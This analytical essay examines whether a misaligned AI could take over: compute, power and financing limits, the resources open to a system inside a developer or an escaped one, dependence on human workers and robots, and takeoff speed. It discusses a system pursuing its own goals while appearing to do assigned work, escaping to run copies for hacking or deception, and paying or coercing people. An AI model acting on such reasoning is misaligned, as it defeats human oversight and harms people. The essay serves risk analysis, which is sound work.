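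The IEA's projection is incompatible with the present growth in chips. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, so each watt delivered about a third more computing every year. At that rate of improvement, growing computing capacity 2.5-fold a year requires 1.9 times as much electricity each year. Epoch AI puts AI's current demand at tens of gigawatts. Even from 20 gigawatts, demand would reach about 250 gigawatts after four years. The IEA's figures imply only about 44 gigawatts of additional average demand from AI by 2030. Either chip growth will slow well before then, or the IEA has badly underestimated how much power developers will find, for instance by installing their own generators instead of waiting for the grid.

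Local opposition has stopped some data centre projects. Data Center Watch, which tracks it in the United States, counted $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build, so the blocked projects amounted to roughly half a gigawatt. Resistance has probably grown since. In November 2026, a Futurism headline described an overwhelming rebuke from voters, and OpenAI responded by promising to build more.

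For a takeover scenario, the timing of these limits matters more than their size. A grid queue or a hostile town council can prevent a data centre from opening in 2028, but doesn't affect those already running. Electricity therefore seriously constrains scenarios that unfold over several years but barely affects one that takes three months.

### What the developers earn and spend

Results for the third quarter of 2026 were published or leaked for both leading independent developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's come from its stock market filing, which is described in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's revenue comes from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Reports of OpenAI's losses differ, and *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives a lower figure than *OpenAI expects $45bn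 cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion |
| Recent growth in compute spending | 4-fold a year | 3-fold a year |

The revenue figures are not quite comparable because, when customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole price and OpenAI counts only its share.

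Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. The company attributed its loss mainly to compute bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its November IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

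OpenAI is in a weaker position. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months before, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections.

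People disagree about whether money will run out before chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that it won't in the near term. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion, the company announced a $50 billion building programme, and investors have since lent nearly that much for it. Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips, agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. Investors lent $4.5 billion without such protection, charging 8.5% interest rather than the 5.75% they charged with it.

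The Information called capital the primary bottleneck, in an article about a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI chips. The article cites a cost of up to $50 billion per gigawatt, which would bring the investment needed by 2030 to nearly $7 trillion. The executives' companies have to raise capital themselves, so they have reason both to notice when lenders hesitate and to complain about it.

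Both accounts can be right, because lenders are betting on future revenue. They will finance enormous projects while revenue triples every year, but may stop quickly if it doesn't. The large technology companies used to pay for construction out of their profits, but they are nearing the point where profits won't cover it. Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending at five of them would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The chip market may also be weakening. In May, Epoch AI reported that the price of renting chips had risen about 30% during the year, but by early December The Information was reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

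### When the economic loop sustains itself

More capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, which make AI more capable. In 2026, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out when loops like this one and the software loop together produce self-sustaining acceleration. Their matrix shows how strongly each input (algorithms, data, and the different kinds of compute) speeds up the growth of every other. For that to happen, the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, must be above 1.

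Cunningham and colleagues turn the condition into a sum of three terms:

software loop + revenue loop through training + revenue loop through research > 1

The first term is the product of three responses, about 0.6 in their calibration. The second multiplies how much revenue rises with capability by how much capability rises with training compute and data. The third covers the path from revenue to experimental and inference compute, then to better algorithms, and back to capability. The formula assumes that 1% more revenue raises investment in each of these inputs by 1%.

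If the software loop is at 0.6, the revenue loops have to add another 0.4 to reach 1. Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate them, but OpenAI's record allows a very rough estimate. Its revenue recently tripled in a year while its computing power quadrupled. If the extra compute caused all of the revenue growth, each 1% increase in compute raised revenue by about 0.8% (log 3 / log 4). But algorithms also improved, and many customers were only just discovering existing products. If compute caused half of the growth, the figure falls to about 0.4, which is the amount needed, before counting any benefit from extra research compute.

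The calculation shows that a software loop too weak to sustain itself may become self-sustaining when combined with revenue, so refuting the software intelligence explosion would not by itself rule out acceleration. The calculation is too crude to show that the threshold has been passed.

The acceleration would be slow, though. Cunningham and colleagues concentrate on the software loop partly because the larger economic loops take longer. Customers have to adopt a new model before it earns anything, and the developer then has to raise money, order chips and find a place to run them. Each cycle takes a year or more unless the developer rents chips that are already installed. During that time, people outside the company can see the construction sites, and rivals can buy from the same suppliers. A misaligned system might benefit from this kind of growth but could hardly use it to take anyone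 by surprise.

### Running into the size of the economy

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their compute faster than the world as a whole because they started with a small share. In an example from Epoch AI, the two begin with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their stock every year while the world's stock triples, so they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry produces chips.

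The industry can't keep expanding computing capacity at its present pace for long unless the economy changes. Epoch AI expects annual investment in AI infrastructure to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and uses $1 trillion as a starting point for 2027. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so increasing new capacity 2.5-fold a year requires increasing spending 1.9-fold. At that rate, annual spending would reach nearly $14 trillion in 2031, more than a tenth of current world output.

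You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI's most important number* that if AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the current size of the world economy in about six years. They use this to argue that within six years either revenue growth will slow or AI will transform the economy, and they don't forecast that the tripling will continue.

People who expect an industrial explosion reply that the economy would grow too. 80,000 Hours cites a model by Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 raise economic growth to 30% a year. In an economy growing that fast from 2027, the $14 trillion would be only about 4% of output by 2031. But until such robots exist in large numbers, developers have to pay for chips out of an economy that grows by a few per cent a year. Cheap robots would relieve this limit if they arrived in 2028, but by 2035 it would already have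 slowed AI progress.

Compute would keep growing for some time after spending reached a limit. If new capacity had been growing 2.5-fold a year and spending then stayed flat, additions would grow only as fast as chips improved. The total stock would still grow by nearly 80% in the first year and nearly 60% in the second, if nobody retired old chips.

### Progress with slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress, as measured by METR's time horizon. The horizon and training compute both grew at steady exponential rates between 2019 and 2025. In the paper's model, compute raises the horizon directly and is also used to run the experiments that produce better algorithms. The horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute, so if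 compute grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

They then replace the historical trend with OpenAI's projection of its compute, which shows slower growth. In one case, AI systems that complete month-long tasks 80% of the time arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

The model assumes that algorithms improve only as fast as compute allows. This rules out a software-only explosion, because automated researchers on fixed hardware cannot speed up progress. The seven-year delay therefore shows what follows if the software loop is weak. It is not evidence that the loop is weak, so it supports the critics less than it first appears to.

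Progress in 2026 also fits the proportional rule poorly. Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. The rule may still hold over longer periods, as it did from 2019 to 2025. But if AI has begun to do a substantial share of the research, the historical link between compute and algorithmic progress could be weakening.

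### Whose chips and whose money

All these figures concern what companies can buy. A misaligned system has access to very different amounts depending on where it is.

An AI system inside a leading developer may not need to acquire anything. The developer has already raised the money, installed the chips and assigned them to AI research, and may have told the system to help build its successor. The system could pursue its own goals while appearing to do its assigned work. Even a small share of the resources would be large, since one per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 17,000 H100s.

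However, the system does not necessarily control the resources it can use. Staff can notice when a job uses more chips than it should, and a payment of any size needs human approval. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A cloud company that discovered the system could cut off its access to the chips without the developer's cooperation.

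An outside system would have to earn, borrow or steal what it needs. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), written when models were much weaker than they are now, METR found no decisive barrier to AI agents supporting themselves and spreading on a large scale. METR estimated that if the agents captured 5% of the revenue from one existing kind of online fraud, they would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

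How much computing power is that? 80,000 Hours uses a price of about $2 an hour for a chip. At that price, $300 million a year rents about 17,000 chips around the clock:

| Resources | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| World's working AI compute, end of 2025 | about 16 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | about 1.7 million |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | over 1 million |
| $300 million a year at $2 an hour | about 17,000 |

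A very successful criminal operation could afford roughly as much computing power as a system inside OpenAI would get from 1% of the company's chips, and AI developers have expanded a lot since 2025. Earning money honestly would not obviously be easier, because an escaped model would have to compete for customers with the company that sells legal copies of it.

A training run of 10^26 operations would take five and a half months on 17,000 chips, each performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The largest runs probably passed that size in 2025. But OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its research compute on final runs in 2024. If the outside system needed experiments in the same proportion, producing one such model would take nearly five years, and the developers would be many generations ahead by then. The system would also need thousands of chips in one place or on very fast connections,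 which is harder to hide than many small rentals.

The outside system could catch up only if it were far better at research than the developers' own AI systems, which would probably include close relatives of it. A scenario in which an escaped system improves itself in secret and overtakes everyone within months should therefore include a way for it to get as many chips as a developer has. It could steal access to a large data centre or win the help of a company or government that owns one, but either would be harder than escaping.

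An AI system outside a developer could be dangerous without training a successor. Chips that would need years to develop a frontier model could run thousands of copies of an existing one, which might be enough for large-scale hacking or for paying and deceiving people. Escape is therefore a poor route to rapid self-improvement but a more plausible route to seizing control. A system that improved inside a developer and then copied itself out would have the advantages of both positions, but when it left it would lose most of the compute it had used to improve.

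## Whether AI could do without human workers and supply chains

An AI system that seized control would still run on machines that people maintain, but gaining control may take little physical work. Dictators don't have to run power stations themselves, as long as the workers keep doing their jobs. Similarly, an AI system with enough money and influence could take over institutions while their staff keep working.

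In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, described what AI would need to sustain itself if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to maintain the power supply and the data centres, and eventually mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power plants. If people were still doing the maintenance when they died, even a very capable AI system might struggle to build and deploy the robots in time.

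### The suicide argument

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that killing all humans would be suicide for an AI that depends on them to keep running. The group is responding to Yudkowsky's picture of a takeover in which everyone on Earth drops dead in the same second. The electricity grid has many parts that break, and people make and fit the replacements. Chips wear out too, and much of the knowledge needed to make new ones exists only in the heads of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship.

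AI Impacts accepts that an AI system might work out how to do everything itself, but says that it could not be confident without practising, and that humans would notice it practising semiconductor manufacturing much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. A system that does not care whether it survives probably has no long-term goals, which weakens the usual reason for expecting it to seize power.

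Blair Fix made a more sweeping version of the argument in 2023, on the blog Economics from the Top Down, by asking what an AI would eat for breakfast. To eat breakfast, a person relies on a supply chain and a metabolism that evolved over billions of years. Machines have neither, and nobody has built robots that forage for energy or repair their own circuits. Fix estimates that ChatGPT would last a few seconds at best if people cut its power and stopped repairing its servers. He doubts that anything but evolution can produce a self-sustaining body, and concludes that AI without such a body poses no existential risk.

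Fix asks a good question, but his conclusion doesn't follow. A modern economy reproduces all its machines even though none of them can copy itself, and human workers are one of the inputs. AI systems would have to replace those workers, which is difficult but doesn't require a billion years of evolution.

The suicide argument also holds only if the system judges its own abilities correctly. A system that wrongly believed it could run the chip industry might kill everyone and then fail to run it. This kind of mistake is plausible, since the models in Epoch AI's invention experiment overstated what they had achieved.

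### How long the machines would last

AI Impacts gives chips a working life of five to seven years. Suppose that chip production had stopped at the end of 2025, when the world had about 16 million H100 equivalents of working AI compute, and that chips last six years on average. If they fail at random, a fraction e^(−t/6) is left after t years. If every chip instead lasts exactly six years, capacity hardly falls at first because most of the stock is new. (In a stock that has been growing 2.5-fold a year, 60% of the chips are less than a year old.) The last column shows what careful maintenance might achieve:

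| Years without new chips | Every chip lasts exactly 6 years | Random failures, 6-year average | Random failures, 20-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 85% | 95% |
| 3 | 94% | 61% | 86% |
| 5 | 60% | 43% | 78% |
| 10 | 0% | 19% | 61% |

If chips failed at random and lasted six years on average, the world would still have about 3 million H100 equivalents after ten years, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Better software could make up for the losses for a while. To keep the same number of copies running, an AI system would have to double its efficiency about every four years, and efficiency has recently been at least tripling every year. Cotra expects these gains to run out eventually, after which the number of copies could grow only by building more hardware.

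Electricity is the more urgent problem. A grid without operators would probably fail within days or weeks, long before many chips wore out. An AI system that killed everyone without warning would therefore need data centres with their own power supply and robots to maintain it.

### Keeping people at work

The simplest reply to the suicide argument is that the system can wait. Waiting is risky because the system's developers may discover its goals or replace it with a newer model, and a rival may act first. But companies may do much of the preparation for it. Cotra expects AI developers, chip factories and equipment makers to automate as fast as they can because it saves time and money. In that case, the system's owners would pay for the robots and train it to make chips, so it would not have to practise in secret.

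An AI system could also pay, persuade or threaten people to keep working. AI Impacts replies that the system would need the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills, and that those people are spread across the world and disagree about politics. This would be a serious obstacle if each of them had to knowingly join an AI takeover. But engineers at a power station already work for owners they have never met. If the system controlled the owners and kept paying wages, most employees might not notice the change.

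An AI system that relied on human workers would need the economy to keep functioning. It therefore could not seize control through a war or an engineered pandemic, which would kill those workers and disrupt the trade that supplies them. This dependence would also give the workers some power. If they learned that an AI was in charge, they could strike or sabotage the machines, and the system would have to respond without destroying its own supplies.

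In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a debate in the magazine *Asterisk* between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the current AI population. They also discuss a halfway stage in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI system tells them what to do, so the workers would need no expertise of their own. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

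Cotra and Lee disagree about how small the human workforce could get. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might need only thousands of human helpers. Lee thinks even almost fully automated work would need people in too many places for that. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. The number matters because an AI system that needs only a few thousand people could find enough willing collaborators or coerce people into helping, while one that needs tens of millions has to keep a whole society working.

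An AI system's dependence on human workers would delay extinction until it no longer needed people, but it would not delay a takeover. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years. A system that seized control in 2030 would still need people for about six years by Cotra's ten-year estimate, or about 46 by Lee's median. It might shorten either period by putting much of the economy to work on robots.

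### Robots that build robots

Economists call this last reply, building robots first, an industrial explosion. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe the process in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). AI systems first make human workers more productive by directing them. Robots then take over the physical work and build more robots, along with the factories and power plants they need. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss the same process in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and think the number of robots could eventually take only months to double.

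The most detailed estimates come from Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, summarises a longer series that uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The first part, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, combines them with data on equipment and its wear to find the fastest rate at which the economy could copy itself:

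x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x is the yearly output of each industry, A the materials used up in production, D the replacement of worn-out equipment, B the stock of equipment and buildings needed per dollar of yearly output, and g the growth rate. All output goes back into production, and nobody consumes anything.

In a hypothetical economy with one industry, each dollar of output uses up 40 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement parts, and producing it requires a stock of equipment worth 80 cents. That leaves 50 cents to invest, so the growth rate g is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63 a year, and output doubles in 1.1 years. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of output and because there would be no workers to staff extra factories.

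Binder uses data from 2017 for about 400 industries, and assumes that robots costing $30,000 each, together with the chips to run them, replace all human workers. With factories running around the clock apart from maintenance, the results are:

| Assumptions, added one at a time | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and chips cost money | 0.79 | 11 months |
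| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Factories and equipment take time to build | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Robot prices affect the doubling time surprisingly little. If robots and the computing power for each worker cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row rises from 11 months to 18.

Today's economy could not start growing this fast, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that energy production, the essential sector that is slowest to expand, would take four to five years to double under the most plausible assumptions. The next doubling would take about half as long. The number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year.

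New production methods could speed up growth. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes an economy that removes offices and other facilities that exist only for people and replaces durable equipment with cheaper, short-lived versions. The economy also brings back older methods that used more labour and less machinery, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, because labour is almost free. In this scenario, output doubles every four to eight months.

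The fourth part, also called *The AI Industrial Explosion*, describes a solar power system whose components need to last only one year. The system and the factories that make it could double in about ten days to a month. Binder warns that robots and chips have longer supply chains and might expand more slowly. A self-sufficient AI population would need both, so the short doubling time for energy is weak evidence of how soon AI could do without people.

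These calculations make a strong case that materials, energy and construction would not prevent rapid growth once machines can do all the work. They don't show whether or when machines will be able to do it. The tables list what a chip factory buys, but they account for its engineers' unwritten knowledge only through wages.

Binder argues that if humans still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This argument works for growth but not for self-sufficiency, because an AI that wiped out humanity would not survive if the remaining 5% of tasks included any that its power supply depends on.

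### What robots and factories can do now

Robots are still far from building themselves. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, faster than in most of Binder's calculations, but from a tiny base. Most of these robots could do little useful work, and customers bought them mainly for research or marketing. Production of four-legged robots, which have real uses in inspection and security, doubled every ten months and reached 81,000. Production of industrial robot arms, a mature product, took about eight years to double.

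Humanoid robot production lags behind plans. The American company Agility's RoboFab factory has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year and makes between 150 and 500. Denain and Rivière find that the current supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, would limit world output to about 500,000 humanoids a year. If robots suddenly became good enough at the end of 2027 to attract almost unlimited demand, they think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. These estimates assume human managers and workers, so superhuman planning or robot labour might speed up the growth in output.

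Even those numbers could be enough. If AI depends on 30 million people who each work 2,000 hours a year, about 7 million robots working around the clock at the same pace could replace them. That is roughly a year's production at the plausible rate. Breakdowns, charging and the need to have robots in thousands of places would raise the number, perhaps several times over. Making robots that can do the work at all is harder than making enough of them.

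Cotra and Lee disagree about what robots lack. Cotra thinks they mainly lack good enough control software, and expects AI progress to supply it. Lee points to hands, which need fine touch and precise force, and to durability, since a robot that goes back to the factory every week is of little use. He gives the example of Starship, which makes simple delivery robots that drive at walking speed. In 2020 the robots seemed to work well and Lee expected them to be widespread soon, but six years later they still are not.

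Lee also thinks the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the world's chip factories if everyone in the industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on much of the industry's knowledge, and that future systems may learn quickly from textbooks and trial and error, though neither Cotra nor Lee can cite a chip factory that runs without people.

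Durability decides whether robot reproduction gets going at all. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, express the condition as:

(r/δ) × e^(K·a) > 1

Here r is the number of new robots each existing robot produces a year, and δ is the fraction that retire each year. The exponential term describes how productivity changes as the robot population (a) grows. If productivity stays constant and robots last five years, each must produce more than 0.2 robots a year for the population to grow, and about 0.9 for it to double annually. If robots last only six months, those figures rise to 2 and 2.7. Nobody can yet estimate r, because human-run industry makes all of today's humanoids.

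Cotra proposes mapping every physical task that AI depends on, from mines to data centres, and tracking how many people the chain still needs. A steady fall in that number would support the ten-year forecast even if few of the machines were humanoid. Lee would pay more attention to humanoid robots because he expects specialised ones to leave the last few per cent of most jobs to humans.

### Rebuilding from salvage

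Some people who expect a fast takeover think an AI could manage with much less preparation. In one online debate, they imagined that everyone had died except for a single AI as clever as a brilliant scientist, running on one chip with a solar panel and two remotely controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and build more robots from car parts. Solar panels last about 30 years, so the AI does not need to restore the grid quickly. Eventually it builds a simple chip industry, using electron beams to draw circuits. This method is far too slow for today's manufacturers, but the machines may be much easier to build than current lithography machines.

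The energy part of this story is plausible. By Binder's figures, a data centre uses about 1.5 kilowatts of electricity per chip. A household's solar panels, which average perhaps one kilowatt over day and night, could therefore run two thirds of a chip. One chip matches the computing power of nearly four human brains on the central estimate Binder uses, although plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. The story fails if the first dangerous AI needs thousands of connected chips, as frontier models do for training.

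Critics first argued that industry would collapse too quickly for an AI to do without human workers. One of them conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild, though very slowly. A harder objection to answer is that each generation of robots built from scrap would be less precise and reliable than the last, while the original robots wore out.

The outcome depends on whether robots multiply faster than chips fail. Growing from two robots to a million takes 19 doublings. If each doubling takes three months, the growth takes under five years, and 45% of the chips still work at the end, assuming they fail at random after an average of six years. If each doubling takes a year, the growth takes 19 years and only 4% of the chips still work, or 39% if they last an average of 20 years.

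A system that prepared even slightly would have a much better chance. Starting with 16,000 working robots, the number of humanoids made in 2025, it would need only six doublings. So the salvage argument better supports the claim that a system could act before every supply chain was automated than the claim that it could act with no robots at all. Neither side has tested this, but an experiment would be easy to design. Researchers could give remotely controlled robots a scrapyard and see whether they can build a working copy of themselves, and whether that copy can build another.

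### Nanotechnology and engineered biology

An AI system might avoid using robots and chip factories. Yudkowsky has long suggested that a superintelligent system would use molecular nanotechnology (tiny machines that assemble materials atom by atom) or engineered organisms that do something similar. If these machines or organisms could copy themselves from common raw materials, the system would not need a global supply chain or the people who run it.

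Living things show that fast self-copying is possible. The fastest algae double every couple of hours, and a reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion* points out that fruit flies can double their total mass in one to three days. The reader proposes growing masses of small creatures and merging them into large biological robots, which would then build ordinary mines and factories. In nature, however, metamorphosis rebuilds the body of a single animal rather than combining thousands. Binder adds that algae can't generate electricity, hold a large rigid shape or send energy over long distances.

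Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such biological comparisons weak evidence. It finds that people have thought hard about how capable AI will become, but almost nobody has worked out how difficult particular technologies would be for it to develop. It suggests estimating, for example, how long a billion AI systems at the level of top human experts would need to develop nanotechnology. Such work has succeeded before, as when Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. However, Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples.

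Optimists about the shortcut point to how much research AI could do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that once AI contributes as much research effort as humans do, its effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year on current trends, while human effort grows by at most 4% a year. According to Epoch AI, Cotra expects a vast population of superhuman AI systems to develop something like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Sceptics reply that researchers would still have to make and test molecules, so experiments could limit the pace, as they may in AI research.

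The first experiments would also need laboratories, equipment and somebody to handle the samples. Cotra imagines AI systems directing humans and robots to do this work. With a nanotechnology shortcut, a system could therefore need help from only the staff of a few laboratories, rather than tens of millions of workers, and the staff might not know what they were building.

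## How far ahead of its rivals one system could get

An AI system that needed only a few laboratories to take control would still have to act before a rival of similar strength could stop it. An early debate about AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, was mainly about whether one system could get far enough ahead to do this.

### The 2008 debate

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in a series of blog posts later published as a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, 2013). Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability", in which a single system would pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours, perhaps while running on a computer in somebody's basement. Hanson expected AI systems, their owners and the surrounding economy to speed up together, as firms traded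 with one another and copied each other's innovations.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance, and offered Douglas Engelbart as the closest real case. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the team never became radically productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

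Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because a better computer mouse does little to improve the brain of the person who designs the next one. He thought the key factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement, and that an AI system that improves its own thinking has a much tighter loop. Hanson did not see why AI systems would build up more of an advantage this way than human teams with good tools.

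They agreed on much of what determines the size of a lead. Hanson listed factors that widen it, such as unequal resources, early wins that make later ones easier, and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Leads shrink when firms need each other's products, share technical standards or leak information. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added a few factors, including the chance that one AI seizes the internet's poorly defended computers and then defends them against other AIs. The dispute was therefore largely about which factors would apply to AI, and some of those predictions are now testable. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about 15 years after the debate, scored them:

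| Question | Yudkowsky in 2008 | Hanson in 2008 | Better prediction so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does powerful AI mainly need? | Better algorithms | Large amounts of knowledge and hardware | Hanson |
| Do advances spread from one project to another? | Hardly, because designs differ too much | Yes, because designs converge | Hanson |
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, promising? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
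| Which comes first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |

The first row matters most for a takeover scenario. Yudkowsky thought that a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human. But modern AI took off in 2012 when researchers used graphics chips to train a much larger neural network than before, and the computing power used in training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020. Spending on computing has kept rising, far beyond what a basement project could afford. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

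Hanson was also right that AI would need a great deal of knowledge, but he expected people to write much of it by hand. Developers instead trained models on vast amounts of text.

On the second row, nearly all developers now use the Transformer, so an improvement to it helps everyone who learns of it. Hanson's prediction has held up less well at the frontier, where companies keep their best methods secret. The review concludes that Hanson probably did a little better overall, but it scored side predictions at a time when AI did little AI research. The main test of both positions will be what happens to the gap between developers once AI systems do most of that research.

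### Decisive strategic advantage and gradual takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the prize in such a race a "decisive strategic advantage" and argued that whether any project gets it depends largely on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff lasts hours or days, the front-runner will probably finish before the next project starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. If it lasts months or years, either outcome is possible, depending on how far apart the projects are.

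A lead in a powerful technology does not automatically produce control. The United States had nuclear weapons four years before the Soviet Union but did not take over the world. Bostrom thought, however, that an AI system might be less restrained than a government by scruples, risk aversion or internal disagreement.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took over from Hanson as the main defender of gradual takeoff, though he gave a fast one roughly a one-in-three chance. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that world output, which now takes about 25 years to double, would double within four years before it ever doubled within one. He argued that somebody would build an AI that is mediocre at improving itself before anybody built one that is great at it, and that even the mediocre one would be valuable enough to change the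 economy. Governments and competitors would then see the transformation coming.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI can become dangerous without showing up in economic statistics. Regulators may keep useful systems off the market, and a misaligned system may hide its abilities until it is ready to act. He also expected sudden jumps, arguing that a country either has a nuclear bomb or doesn't, and that the step from chimpanzees to humans brought language, science and weapons after hundreds of millions of years in which larger brains had made much less difference. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities. AI companies, he argued, are already looking for every change that makes their models more useful, which leaves fewer large gains to find.

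Research in 2026 fits Christiano's argument, since AI sped up research at Anthropic well before it could do that research alone. But according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), by November 2026 Christiano was predicting very rapid progress very soon and a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and was calling for a pause. A takeover that early would almost certainly come before world output had doubled over a four-year period, so the economic warning he had earlier forecast would not arrive in time.

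Even when AI progress is smooth, it can be fast enough that a developer a few months ahead has a far more capable system than its nearest rival.

### What acceleration does to a lead

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader, and each developer's progress becomes four times as fast when it reaches the same threshold, such as fully automated research. The table measures progress in months of work at the old pace, counted from the threshold:

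| Months after the leader crosses | Leader | Follower | Gap | Gap if the follower never speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | −3 | 15 | 15 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 12 | 48 | 24 | 24 | 42 |
| 24 | 96 | 72 | 24 | 78 |

After a year, the follower is still six months behind the leader, but those six months now represent 24 months of progress at the old pace. If the follower never speeds up, because it lacks the chips or the key idea, the gap after a year is 42 months of progress at the old pace, and it keeps growing.

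If a follower repeats the leader's path a few months behind, the gap in capability equals whatever the leader achieved in those months. That gap could be enormous if progress is fast enough, so people who say that leads are only a few months and people who say that a small lead could become enormous can both be right.

The same rule works when progress keeps accelerating. Suppose that in the growth model, the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency after full automation takes one month. By the time a follower three months behind automates its own research, the leader's algorithms have become about 9 times as efficient if r is 1.2 and 7 times if r is 0.8. With a six-month lead, the factors are about 170 and 36. For a short lead, whether the software loop sustains itself hardly affects the gap, while the loop's initial speed and the length of the lead matter much more.

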